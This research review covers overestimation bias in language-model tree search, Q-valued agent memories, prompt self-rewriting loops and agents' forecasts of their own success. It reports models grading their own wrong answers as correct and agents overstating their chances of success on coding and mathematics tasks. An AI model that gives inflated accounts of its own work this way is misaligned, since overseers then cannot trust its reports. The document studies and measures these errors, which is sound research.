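| RAP | Planning, logic | Highest average reward of any continuation tried |
| PG-TD | Code | Highest share of tests passed so far |
| RethinkMCTS | Code | Highest reward so far |
| MCTSr | Mathematics | Midpoint of its old value and the best child's reward |
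| LE-MCTS | Mathematics | Running average of the best child's value |

Wei and colleagues recommend the maximum for code and averages for mathematics. A program that passes reliable tests solves the task however many other attempts failed, and luck cannot inflate the maximum when the test is exact. In mathematics, a correct final answer can come from faulty reasoning, so a high average is better evidence of sound reasoning than a high maximum.

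RAP and LE-MCTS take the maximum over learned scores, so the bias should arise there. Park and colleagues argue that a node is acceptable if it has at least one good child. This holds when the values are exact, but noise can give a mediocre child a high score. LE-MCTS nevertheless averaged 73.8% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 69.9% for picking the best complete answer from several models.

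### Valid branches that the search discards

The most direct evidence about errors in choosing comes from *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025), which compares step-level beam search with repeated sampling, where the model writes independent solutions. They tested Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B on GSM8K and the competition problems of MATH, and measured *coverage*, the share of problems for which at least one generated solution was correct.

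With one solution per problem, search was clearly better, by more than 20 percentage points on GSM8K with a process reward model. With an outcome value model on MATH, repeated sampling overtook search at 4 solutions per problem and led by about 20 points at 32. With the process reward model on GSM8K, repeated sampling was already ahead at 16 solutions per problem and led by about 5 points at 32.

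Search had an advantage in this comparison because it generated eight candidates at each step for every one it kept, and so used much more computation per finished solution. However, coverage leads to accuracy only if there is a way to recognize the correct solution among the 32.

Yu and colleagues then identified where each failed search went wrong. Between 77% and 89% of failures, depending on the model and task, came from the verifier, meaning that the search dropped every valid partial solution among the candidates. In the rest, the model had written no valid candidate at some step. Their definition of "valid" was broad. On MATH, a partial solution counted if at least one of 16 attempted completions reached the correct answer. A partial solution with a 5% chance of success would pass that test 56% of the time, so some of the discarded ones were unlikely to succeed anyway.

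Discarding a valid branch is a different error from inflating the root value. In the worked tree, the root estimate is 2.34 too high, but the choice of branch does no harm because all the leaves are equally good. Conversely, a verifier could underrate every candidate and still rank the only valid one last. Pruning errors also accumulate differently, because they build up even when no inflated value passes from one step to another. If each selection keeps a valid branch with probability 95%, the branch survives ten selections 60% of the time and thirty selections 21% of the time.

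The two errors can share a cause. When Yu and colleagues generated more candidates but kept the same number, coverage did not improve and sometimes fell. With more candidates, invalid branches have more chances to score highly, as in best-of-n. Random noise is probably not the whole explanation, because the deficit was larger on difficulty levels missing from the training data. With the outcome value model and 32 solutions, search trailed by 23.9 points on the hardest MATH problems when training had covered that level, and by 32.8 when it had not.

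They tested two ways of relying less on the verifier. One picks the surviving candidates at random, with probabilities that rise with the score and become more even at higher temperatures. The other has the model complete each candidate once, scores the completed solution with the same verifier, and mixes that score with the original one. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in how often a selection kept at least one valid candidate. The search kept 8 of 64 candidates. The last two columns show results for the levels missing from training.

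| Remedy | GSM8K | MATH | MATH level 4 | MATH level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw, temperature 0.1 | +1.6 | +2.8 | +8.7 | +5.3 |
| Random draw, temperature 1 | +2.0 | +5.4 | +11.8 | +10.3 |
| Random draw, temperature 10 | +1.6 | +6.1 | +11.2 | +11.2 |
| Completion score, weight 0.5 | +1.3 | −0.8 | +2.1 | +1.8 |
| Completion score, weight 1 | +1.8 | +1.7 | +6.0 | +2.5 |

At temperature 10, selection is almost random, because the scores estimate probabilities and so lie roughly between 0 and 1, which makes the best-scoring candidate only about 1.1 times as likely to survive as the worst. Yet eight candidates selected this way included a valid one more often than the verifier's top eight did. One possible reason is that the top eight are often near-copies of one another, while a random eight are more varied. These gains apply to single selections, and the final accuracy of a search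 could improve by less.

### Less noisy verifiers

Another approach is to reduce the noise in the scores. To do this, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Get Lost in the Trees*, changed how they trained the verifier and how they used it. They had found that a verifier often gave very different scores to solutions that were all correct, especially on hard problems, which made searches jump between branches and leave many unfinished.

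In training, they replaced the observed outcome G_i with a TD(λ) target, a weighted average of that outcome and the verifier's own estimates of later states in the same solution:

(1−λ) Σ_t λ^(t−1) v(s_i+t) + λ^(T−i−1) G_i

Here T is the number of steps, and λ was 0.8. This target, like the bootstrapped targets of a PPO critic, takes no maximum, so it has no built-in upward bias.

The search averaged the scores of two verifiers. In the worked tree, this would lower the root estimate under the maximum rule from 2.34 to 1.66 if the verifiers' errors were independent, and to 2.03 if their errors had a correlation of 0.5. Using the two as a double estimator, where one verifier chooses the branch and the other estimates its value, would remove the bias if their errors were independent, but the choice would then depend on only one verifier's scores.

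The test on GSM8K used an 8-billion-parameter model and best-first search, which always continues the highest-scoring unfinished branch.

| Verifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained on outcomes | 83.6% |
| Trained with TD(λ) | 84.3% |
| Two verifiers trained on outcomes | 84.8% |
| Two verifiers trained with TD(λ) | 85.2% |

The full improvement is about 21 of 1,319 questions, and TD(λ) alone accounts for about nine, so the ranking of the separate remedies is uncertain. Using both remedies also raised accuracy by 1.6 to 2.3 points in each of four search algorithms. On MATH, where only the averaging was new, the gains were 0.6 to 2.0 points. The accuracy figures don't show whether the root values became less inflated, because less noise also improves the ranking of branches.

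### Larger searches and current systems

A larger search can give worse answers even when it averages values over visits. In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) ran an AlphaZero-style search with Llama2-7B, an older language model. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 56.7% with 6,000–8,000 tokens per problem to 53.6% with 16,000–18,000. The search had concentrated on a few branches, and it then chose the one with the most visits.

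The remedy leaves the value model and the averaging backup unchanged. At the root, it divides the visits evenly among the candidates, drops the worse half, and repeats until one is left. It also adds random noise to the initial ranking. Accuracy at the largest budget rose to 58.4%. The decline therefore depended on how the search distributed its visits as well as on the value model's errors. Early commitment can similarly trap a policy during training.

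Duplicate branches also waste visits. "3 + 4 = 7" and "4 + 3 = 7" are the same step, but an ordinary search counts them separately. Wang and colleagues merged such branches and cut the tokens used by best-first search on GSM8K from 2,470 to 880 per problem, with slightly higher accuracy. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a learned visit count that similar branches share. This method outperformed strong tree searches on five mathematics and seven search benchmarks.

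Wei and colleagues report that tree search often improves accuracy by 10% to 40% over a single greedy answer when the final result can be checked reliably. In open-ended tasks the gains are usually marginal, and with a poor reward model extra search can lower accuracy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists the research system rStar and DeepMind's theorem prover AlphaProof among systems that use tree search. AlphaProof is a favourable case because a proof checker verifies its results.

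There is less evidence that general-purpose models use such a search. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that it had tried tree search while developing its R1 model and had not succeeded, partly because a good value model was hard to train. Most of the experiments above used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and they do not show whether current GPT, Claude and Gemini models search over learned values when they answer.

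### When search results become training data

An inflated root value affects only the current problem if the developer discards the tree afterward, but training the value model on root values carries the inflation into later searches. In the worked tree, the maximum rule would train the model to value states like the root at 2.34. If such states became the leaves of the next search and the scores had fresh errors of the same size, the next root would average 4.69 and the one after that 7.03. With the averaging rule and half the visits going to the best-looking child, the three estimates would be about 0.62, 1.24 and 1.86. Real outcomes at the ends of paths limit this growth, and an estimated probability of success can't exceed 1.

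AlphaZero avoids the loop by training its value network on the final result of each game, not on the search's estimate. It also trains the network's move probabilities to match the search's visit counts. A branch overvalued by chance can therefore become more likely to be searched again, but its inflated value does not become a training target.

Systems for language models vary in how much they rely on outcomes. *Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes a design in which a checker supplies the true reward at the end of each path during training, which keeps the value model's predictions from diverging. The checker is unavailable when the system answers real questions, so the search then relies on the value model alone. *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes* (2025) uses n-step returns, which sum n observed rewards and normally add an estimate of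 what follows, so some estimation error can re-enter the target. *Direct Value Optimization* (2025) trains the language model itself on values estimated by tree search. Q♯ labels partial answers with the outcomes of the reference model's completions, so the search's estimates never enter its labels.

A value model can also overestimate the chance of success if it is trained on outcomes from a stronger procedure than the one that will use its estimates. Suppose a model solves a problem in 10% of single attempts. A search with 64 independent attempts and an exact checker finds a solution 99.9% of the time. A value model trained on whether the search succeeded will learn 0.999, which is correct for the search. If an agent then uses that number to decide whether to risk a single attempt, it will overestimate its chance of success tenfold, even though the training scores contained no noise.

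## Memories and self-edits chosen by noisy scores

An agent built around a language model can learn even when the model's weights are frozen. After each task the agent saves a record of what it did, and before later tasks it reads some of those records. If each record has an estimated usefulness and the agent prefers the records with the highest estimates, it is doing value learning again, with memories in place of actions. Some agents also rewrite their own instructions and keep whichever version scores best on a small test.

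### Q-values attached to memories

An early design, REMEMBERER, keeps the max of Q-learning. *Large Language Models Are Semi-Parametric Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2023) describes its memory as a table in which each row holds a task, an observation, an action and an estimate of that action's value. The target for each estimate includes the highest value among the actions recorded for the next observation. Free-text actions cannot all be listed, so the method gives every unrecorded action a value of 0.

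All four conditions for a compounding bias hold here. The zero adds further bias, even with only one recorded action, because the max can never fall below it. If that action is truly worth 0 and its estimate has a normal error with standard deviation 1, the larger of the estimate and 0 averages 0.40. REMEMBERER also uses a learning rate of 1/N, where N counts the updates to an entry. In van Hasselt's roulette experiment, that schedule inflated the values more than the other one he tried.

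Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemRL*, write down the same update, max included, and then use a simpler one:

Q ← Q + α (r − Q)

Here r is the outcome of the task. The agent chooses memories by collecting those whose original tasks resemble the new one, then ranking them by a weighted sum of similarity and Q. Each Q is a running average of the results the agent got with that memory in its context. The target includes no other estimate, so errors can't compound.

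Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a fixed model and a stable mix of tasks, these estimates are unbiased in the long run, with a variance of at most α/(2−α) times that of the reward. The highest estimate will still tend to be too high. Suppose ten memories each lead to success half the time, and α is 0.1. The errors can then have a standard deviation of up to 0.115. At that limit, if the errors are roughly normal and independent, the top-ranked memory will have an estimated value of about 0.68 on average. After that memory is retrieved ten more times, its expected excess falls from 0.18 to 0.06.

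### MemQ step by step

MemRL credits a memory only for tasks in which the agent reads it. But a memory can also help the agent write a better memory, which then helps with later tasks. Liao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *MemQ*, pass credit back along such chains:

1. The agent collects memories similar enough to the task, scores each one by a weighted sum of similarity and Q, and usually reads the top k. With probability ε it reads k random ones from the collection instead.
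2. It attempts the task and receives a reward R from the environment.
3. The model condenses the attempt into a new memory. The starting Q of this memory is the average Q of the memories the agent has just read, its "parents".
4. For each parent m, the method computes the error δ = R + γ Q(new memory) − Q(m).
5. The same error also goes to the parents' own parents and further back, with weight (γλ)^d after d steps. The method averages all the contributions a memory receives, caps the result and adds it to that memory's Q.

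Although the paper's title mentions Q-learning, step 4 takes no maximum and is closer to SARSA, which uses the value of the action the agent actually took. Liao and colleagues prove that, for a fixed history of tasks and memories, the Q-values converge to a weighted sum of the rewards and a few fixed starting values. Lucky and unlucky rewards would therefore cancel on average if luck did not affect which memories the agent reads.

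Step 1 breaks that condition because it chooses the memories with the highest scores as parents. If the agent ranks ten equally good memories by Q alone, and their errors are normal with standard deviation 1, the new memory inherits the average error of the top-ranked memories.

| Memories read | Average error in the new memory's starting Q |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.54 |
| 3 | 1.07 |
| 5 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0 |

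MemQ thus meets the noise condition, and its ranking acts as a softened maximum. It uses the same Q-values to choose the parents and to set the value of the new memory, which then enters the parents' next targets. So all four conditions hold to some degree, even though the formula contains only an average. The similarity term and the random draws weaken the effect.

Real rewards also lower inflated values, but bootstrapping slows the correction. The error in step 4, averaged over the parents, is R − (1−γ)Q̄, where Q̄ is the parents' average Q. If Q̄ is too high by x, the expected correction is proportional to (1−γ)x. If the same memories are retrieved ten times with α = 0.1, the excess shrinks by 65% at γ = 0 but by only 10% at γ = 0.9, ignoring step 5.

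Liao and colleagues measured success rates but did not test whether the Q-values were too high. On new tasks from five benchmarks, MemQ averaged 56.2%, MemRL 53.2% and an agent without memory 48.5%. Setting γ to 0 lowered the success rate by 5.7 percentage points on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and by 2.4 on BFCL, which tests function calls, so bootstrapping did more good than harm. But raising γ from about 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the success rate on LiveCodeBench from roughly 63% to 56%. Accumulated overestimates could explain that drop, though the highest values of γ worked best on BFCL.

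The Q-values do correlate with success. On AutomationBench, a set of office workflows, the agent succeeded in 16.7% of attempts when its top-ranked memory had a Q-value in the lowest range, and in 91.5% when the value was between 0.7 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. But we can't infer from this how much the memory contributed, because memories of easy tasks will have high values whether they help or not.

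### Credit that a memory has not earned

Even unlimited data would not fix that last problem. Suppose the agent reads an irrelevant memory only on easy tasks, where the agent succeeds 90% of the time anyway. The memory's Q approaches 0.9. Another memory, read only on hard tasks, raises the success rate there from 20% to 50%. Its Q approaches 0.5, so a ranking by Q puts the useless memory first.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoMeRL*, separate this error from noise. Let μ be the average outcome when the agent reads a memory, θ the amount the memory itself adds, and σ² the variance of the outcomes. After n uses, the mean squared error of Q as an estimate of θ is

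(μ − θ)² + σ²/n

More feedback shrinks only the second term. *RoMeRL* calls the worst case the *memory-reward trap*, in which a useless or harmful memory appears alongside better-than-baseline results. A double estimator wouldn't help, because a second Q learned from other runs would approach the same μ. Making the agent try rarely used memories more often gave more memories some feedback, but task performance fell, which *RoMeRL* attributes to irrelevant memories sharing the credit for successes.

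*Causal Memory Policy* (2026) argues that retrieval nonetheless needs some randomness. If a fixed rule decides what the agent reads, there are no comparable tasks with and without a given memory, so its contribution can't be identified. Both findings can be right, because random retrieval allows this comparison but a running average of raw outcomes doesn't use it.

### Memories that the agent grades itself

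MemRL and MemQ receive their rewards from the environment. Outside benchmarks there is often nothing to check an answer against, so the agent, or another model, grades it. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, found such grades lenient. On factual questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its own wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 marked 41% and GPT-5.4-mini 54%. (The reference judgements differed between models, so the figures don't rank them.)

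A high grade can make a wrong memory rank higher, so that the agent reads it more often, or can make the agent trust it more after reading it. The main experiment isolates the second effect by retrieving the four most similar past episodes for each question, regardless of their grades, and showing the agent the grade next to each one. It uses BIRD, a benchmark of 1,534 questions that the agent answers by writing database queries in SQL. The same model plans, writes the queries and does the grading.

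| Agent | First run | Second run | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 52.4% | 52.4% | 52.4% |
| Self-graded memory | 53.8% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Memory with corrected grades | 55.7% | 58.1% | 56.9% |

The correction, LUCID, changes only the stored grades, without using the right answer. It lowers an episode's grade to 0 if the query crashed, timed out, gave different results when repeated, or returned no answer to a question that should have one. It also does this if the query searches for a name that isn't in the question, since the agent has probably copied that name from another memory. About 90% of the flagged episodes were wrong. The 95% intervals for the gain over self-graded memory were 0.2 to 3.6 points in the first run and 2.1 to 5.6 in the second, so the gain looks real, but two runs are too few to estimate its size precisely. Uncorrected memory also did better than no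 memory.

This is not maximization bias, because retrieval ignored the grades and so never took a maximum over them. The grades were also too high before the agent reused anything. On BIRD, the agent marked 90% of its right queries and 76% of its wrong ones as correct. At an accuracy of 54%, it would mark about 84% of its answers as correct. If the grades had only random, unbiased noise, their average over all episodes would have been 54%, and only episodes selected for their high grades would have looked better than they were.

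Asadolahi and colleagues also argue that the error compounds, because wrong memories cause new mistakes, which then enter the memory with good grades. If the agent errs at rate e, and its grader passes wrong answers at rate ℓ and right ones at rate s, the share of trusted memories that are wrong is

eℓ / [eℓ + (1−e)s]

They estimate that e is 0.32 when none of the retrieved memories is wrong, and that it rises by 0.38 times the share that is wrong. The observed share was 42%. The formula settles at 45% with this feedback and gives 28% without it.

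The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the 28% figure is based on an error rate of only 32%. The agent without memory answered 47.6% of questions wrongly, for which the formula gives 43%. An agent that never read its memories would therefore have stored about as many wrong ones. The gain from LUCID is better evidence that overrated memories do harm, because only the grades changed in that comparison.

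In the factual memory bank written by Claude Haiku, second opinions from other models improved the stored grades much less than external evidence did. The correlation between the stored grades and the truth was 0.22. Correcting the grades with the largest GPT-5.4 model raised it to 0.32, and the average verdict of three GPT-5.4 models raised it to 0.27. A verifier that looked up external evidence raised it to 0.81. Averaging would have helped much more if the graders had been independent and each had a fair idea of the answers.

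Asadolahi and colleagues conclude that the graders share the original model's mistakes, and report that the stronger graders' errors correlate with the original errors at about 0.3. But they compute both errors by subtracting the same truth, which alone creates a correlation. If half the answers are right, the errors of two graders flipping separate coins would correlate at 0.5. So the GPT models may share Claude's mistakes, or they may not know the answers. Evidence from outside the models fixes either problem, but more verdicts of the same kind do not.

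### Rewriting instructions and keeping the best

Here each test item is scored exactly, and the noise comes from having few items. Hu and Tang, whose formula for how much the winner's score is overstated also describes best-of-n, let Qwen2.5 models rewrite their own instructions. In each of 20 generations, the model saw its current instruction and four failures, then wrote four new versions. The loop scored them on n selection items and kept the best one if it beat the current instruction. It reused the same n items in every generation, as most such systems do. Hu and Tang measured true accuracy on 600 held-out items.

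The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Hu and Tang fixed the hypotheses and the design before the main study, which had eight runs per setting. In the table, "gain" is the improvement in held-out accuracy over the starting instruction, and "excess" is the final selection score minus held-out accuracy, both in percentage points.

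| Model and task | Gain, 16 items | Excess, 16 items | Gain, 256 items | Excess, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

The final selection score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. On Banking77, the loops using 16 items ended slightly worse than they had started, even though their selection scores rose by 12.5 points. The excess clearly comes from selection noise, since it shrinks as the noise does. The larger set also led to better instructions on TREC, but made no detectable improvement on the other two tasks.

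The inflated score does feed back into later choices, but in the opposite direction to Q-learning, because it becomes the score that the next rewrite must beat. Suppose the current instruction has a true accuracy of 60% but got 12 of the 16 items right. A rewrite with a true accuracy of 65% must get at least 13 right to replace it. If the rewrite's luck is independent of the current instruction's, it has a 13% chance of doing so. If both were scored on fresh items, the rewrite would win about 54% of the time.

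Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism *lock-in*, and their data are consistent with it. With 16 items, replacing an instruction that had won on the same items overstated the gain by 5.2 points on average, while their model predicts 9.7 for fresh items. The total overstatement, relative to the starting instruction's own, still grew from 7.6 points in the first three generations to 13.6 in the last ten. It is unclear whether lock-in prevents real improvements. In the one setting where they drew new items every generation, the final gain was no higher.

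Stricter acceptance rules didn't help either:

- A significance test against the current instruction gave up 7.4 points of held-out gain on TREC for the 1.5B model and 12.3 for the 7B model, because 16 items rarely produce a significant difference.
- A Bayesian rule, which shrank measured gains towards what earlier pilot runs had found, ended 2.1 points below simple acceptance (95% interval from −4.3 to +0.1).
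- Choosing the best rewrite on half of the items and confirming it on the other half ended 1.6 points below, with a standard error of 1.2.

The last rule borrows the idea of Double Q-learning, but it leaves only eight items for selection and eight for confirmation. It reuses the same sixteen in every generation, so the confirming half soon stops being independent. Leaving selection unchanged and measuring its result separately did work. Scoring only the first and latest instructions on 64 unused items removed the average bias of the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points, with about a tenth as much evaluation as the loop itself.

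Dedicated prompt optimizers have the same problem. GEPA keeps a pool of instructions and returns the one with the best validation score. When it started from an already strong program with 16 validation items, its scores implied an improvement of 25 points on both TREC and Banking77, but the real improvements were 1.6 and 4.1 points. The instructions were for Qwen3.5-4B, and a 27-billion-parameter model rewrote them. The study doesn't cover agents with tools, where outcomes vary between attempts and the noise would probably be larger.

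### Lessons written after bad luck

Many agents store advice instead of scores. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether chance affects that advice. The study used 256 invented work tasks, each with two interchangeable tools and a log of several hundred runs. The better tool had succeeded in 80% to 93% of its runs and the worse one in 50% to 70%. A scripted previous run used one of the tools and either succeeded or hit a temporary error. A model wrote a lesson from that run using the instructions from ReasoningBank, a published memory system. A fresh session of the same model then received the full log, the previous result and one memory, and chose a tool for the next run.

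The table shows how often 11 models, on average, chose the worse tool.

| Previous run | With the lesson from that run | With the lesson from the opposite outcome | With an irrelevant memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better tool failed | 11.6% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Better tool succeeded | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Worse tool succeeded | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Worse tool failed | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

In a sample task, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs (84.2%), and the other tool had a success rate of 60.4%. One more failure should hardly matter, since it lowers the better tool's rate only to 83.8%. But after a chance failure, the lesson the model wrote for itself made it nearly 30 times as likely to choose the worse tool.

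Bad luck with the better tool led the agents to switch to the worse one. The lesson from a lucky success with the worse tool had almost no effect, though it should have drawn them to that tool if they simply overrated whatever happened to go well. In Q-learning terms, the error looks like an underestimate of the best action. An agent that switches tools for this reason makes a poor choice without expecting too much from it, so a search for inflated expectations would miss the mistake.

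Nakayashiki offers an explanation that the study did not test. After a failure, the model is instructed by ReasoningBank to work out why the attempt failed and how to recover, which presupposes that something was wrong with the attempt. After a lucky success, the log itself contains evidence against the worse tool. In some examples, the lesson recommended switching tools after an error *within* a run, and the model in the later session applied this to its first choice in a new run.

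Two changes to the instructions reduced the problem. Asking the model to judge the decision by what was known beforehand lowered the rate from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using a single instruction for both outcomes, with an explicit option to recommend no change, lowered it to 3.1%. Neither change worked for every model. All the failures in the study were meaningless, so the changes might also stop an agent from learning that a tool has really broken.

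Most of the effect came from tasks where the log didn't show whether failures were independent. The lesson raised the rate by about 18 points in those tasks, but a recent failure could reasonably suggest a current fault. When the log showed that failures were independent, the lesson raised the rate by about 4 points, and choosing the worse tool was clearly an error. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool in 39% of cases after a chance failure, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did.

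The study followed each lesson for only one decision. Over many runs, a lesson that wrongly steers the agent away from the better tool could outlast an equally mistaken lesson in favour of a bad tool, because an agent that avoids the better tool never sees it succeed. MemRL's ranking could have the same weakness, because a good memory that fails a few times by chance drops down the list, and the agent may never read it again.

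## Overconfidence measured in language-model agents and how to find its cause

Language-model agents usually overestimate their chance of success when asked to estimate it. In one study, an agent gave its coding tasks an average 77% chance of success but solved only 22% of them. Such a gap resembles the inflated values of a Q-learner, but several unrelated causes would also produce it, and the published measurements were not designed to distinguish between these causes.

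### Forecasts on coding tasks

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software changes that typically span several files. A separate agent running on the same model estimated the probability of success at several points. Before the attempt, this agent could read the code but not run or change it. During the attempt, it judged the progress so far. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished patch and was either simply asked for an estimate or told to look for bugs first.

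| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Forecast before the attempt | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| After 25% of the steps | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| After 50% | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| After 75% | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Review of the patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Review that looks for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

The forecasts fell during the attempt, but by about as much for attempts that succeeded as for those that failed, so the drop carried little information about the outcome. Searching for bugs also lowered GPT's forecasts equally for good and bad patches. Rescaling the forecasts from GPT's ordinary reviews to fit the actual results calibrated them far better. Gemini's and Claude's forecasts fell further on bad patches than on good ones, though with 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance.

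In the first experiment of *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut asked models to forecast their own success before attempting each of 1,140 short Python tasks. Every Llama, GPT and Claude model tested predicted more successes than it achieved, although most models' forecasts distinguished easy tasks from hard ones better than chance. The more capable models overestimated less only in the Claude family.

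In another experiment, the models worked through tasks from SWE-bench Verified and gave a new forecast after every tool call. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they went on, whereas Claude Opus 4.5 in Kaddour's study lost confidence until it was too pessimistic. The two studies used different models, and the judging agent in Kaddour's study had instructions to look for signs of confusion, which may account for some of the difference.

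Barkan and colleagues also measured what overconfidence costs. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, paying $1 for a correct solution and charging $1 for a wrong one. The model could solve half the contracts on average, so accepting all of them would earn nothing on average, while perfectly predicting which ones it could solve would earn 50 cents per contract offered. After each contract the model accepted, they told it whether its solution was correct.

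GPT-4.1 kept accepting most contracts and earned roughly nothing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline about half and made a profit, although its forecasts fell much less than its acceptance rate. No model's average forecast fell to 50%, even after repeated failures.

The decisions were sensible given the forecasts. For each model, a cut-off on the stated probability predicted nearly all its choices, and the models were risk-averse, so they demanded better than even odds. But an agent that uses a cut-off can still lose money if its forecasts are too high. If a model overstates its chances by 30 percentage points and accepts a contract after stating a 65% chance of success, its real chance is 35% and it loses 30 cents per contract on average.

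However, the forecasts and decisions may match only because the prompt required the model to write its probability and then its decision on the same line. A model that has just written "80%" will probably write "yes" next, whether or not it would otherwise have relied on that number.

### Newer models and chosen problems

Overconfidence persists in 2026 models. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models forecast their success on two sets of terminal tasks before starting, using only the task descriptions. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 and 15 percentage points, and two 9-billion-parameter models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points.

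A much larger gap appeared when a model selected its own problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 unsolved conjectures from geometric analysis that it gave at least even odds of settling. They removed those that were already solved or badly stated, which left 87. The model's average forecast was a 61.7% chance of success, but it settled nine of the 87, or 10.3%, with proofs or counterexamples checked in the proof language Lean.

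This design can produce the winner's curse. If a model rates thousands of conjectures with some random error and keeps only those it rates highly, it will keep many that it overrated by chance. It is not yet clear whether this effect could explain a gap of 51 points.

The formula from best-of-n selection gives a rough answer. Suppose the forecasts for all the conjectures the model might have listed were right on average and merely noisy. An item's expected chance of success is then

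mean + h² (forecast − mean)

where h² is the share of the variation in forecasts that reflects real differences. To turn an average forecast of 61.7% into a success rate of 10.3%, h² can be at most 0.17, because the mean can't be below zero. Among the 87 conjectures, 10 extra points of forecast should then bring at most 1.7 extra points of success. A straight line fitted to the published results rises by about 8 points instead, with a standard error of about 3.

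That is more consistent with forecasts that were consistently too high than with noise alone. The evidence is weak because it rests on nine successes, several of them on linked problems. The request for conjectures with at least a 50% chance may also have raised the forecasts, because it ruled out any below that level.

### Contests that both sides expect to win

Researchers can detect overconfidence in a contest without judging who won, because the two sides' chances of winning must add up to 100%. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) staged 60 debates among ten models, including o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and assigned the sides. After each of three speeches, every debater privately stated its probability of winning.

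| Debate | After the first speech | After the last speech |
|---|---|---|
| Two different models | 72.9% | 83.3% |
| Two copies of one model | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| Two copies, told that the chance is 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% |

In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides put their chance of winning above 75% by the end. Prompting the models to consider why their opponent might win reduced the rise in their confidence over the debate from about 10 percentage points to 3.

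The rise may have occurred because each debater gave its estimate after seeing its own latest speech but not its opponent's. It differs from the compounding in Q-learning because nothing in these debates updated one value estimate from another. The debaters also hadn't chosen the topic, the side or the opponent, so the selection of an overrated option can't explain their high opening forecasts. Nor can it explain Kaddour's results on randomly drawn tasks.

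### A stated probability is not a value estimate

A Q-learner stores its value estimates, compares them to choose an action, and learns from the highest one. A language model that answers a question with "80%" has generated a few tokens. Maximization bias can explain that number only if some part of training maximized over noisy estimates, the resulting inflation reached the model's weights, and that inflation affects the model's answer. None of the forecasting studies tests any of these steps.

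Models' stated confidence also seems only loosely related to any internal estimate. Claude Opus 4.5's average forecast for the same 100 tasks ranged from 17% to 64%, depending on when and how Kaddour and colleagues asked. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) reports that models state different levels of confidence for answers that mean the same thing.

A model's stated confidence in an answer can depend on who appears to have written it. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open-weight models a multiple-choice question with an answer already filled in, and asked how likely it was to be correct. They put the same answer either in the model's own turn of the conversation or in the user's. On average, the models stated probabilities 18 points higher when the answer appeared to be their own.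 For GPT-5.2, the difference was 11 points.

The experimenters filled in each of the four options in turn, so the models hadn't chosen any of them. *Ownership bias* raises a model's confidence in an answer that merely looks like its own choice, so it is easy to mistake for the winner's curse.

### What changes after pretraining

If maximization during reinforcement learning caused the overconfidence, it should be absent beforehand. Whether it is depends on how one measures confidence.

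Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. Models that had only been pretrained were well calibrated by this measure when they answered without writing out their reasoning. Models with further training were often overconfident.

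Their explanation starts from the pretraining loss, which is higher when a model assigns a lower probability to the actual text. Suppose a model assigns 70% probability to its top answer on each of a set of two-way questions, and that answer is right 60% of the time. The average loss is 0.696. Lowering the probability to 60% reduces the loss to 0.673, so training favours correcting the overconfidence, provided the model can predict which answer will be its top one.

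A reward for correctness has the opposite effect. On the same questions, a model that gives its favourite answer 60% of the time is right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time, and one that always gives its favourite answer is right 60% of the time. Maximizing the reward therefore raises the sampled confidence to 100%, while accuracy reaches only 60%. The rewards in this example are exact, and no estimate is ever too high.

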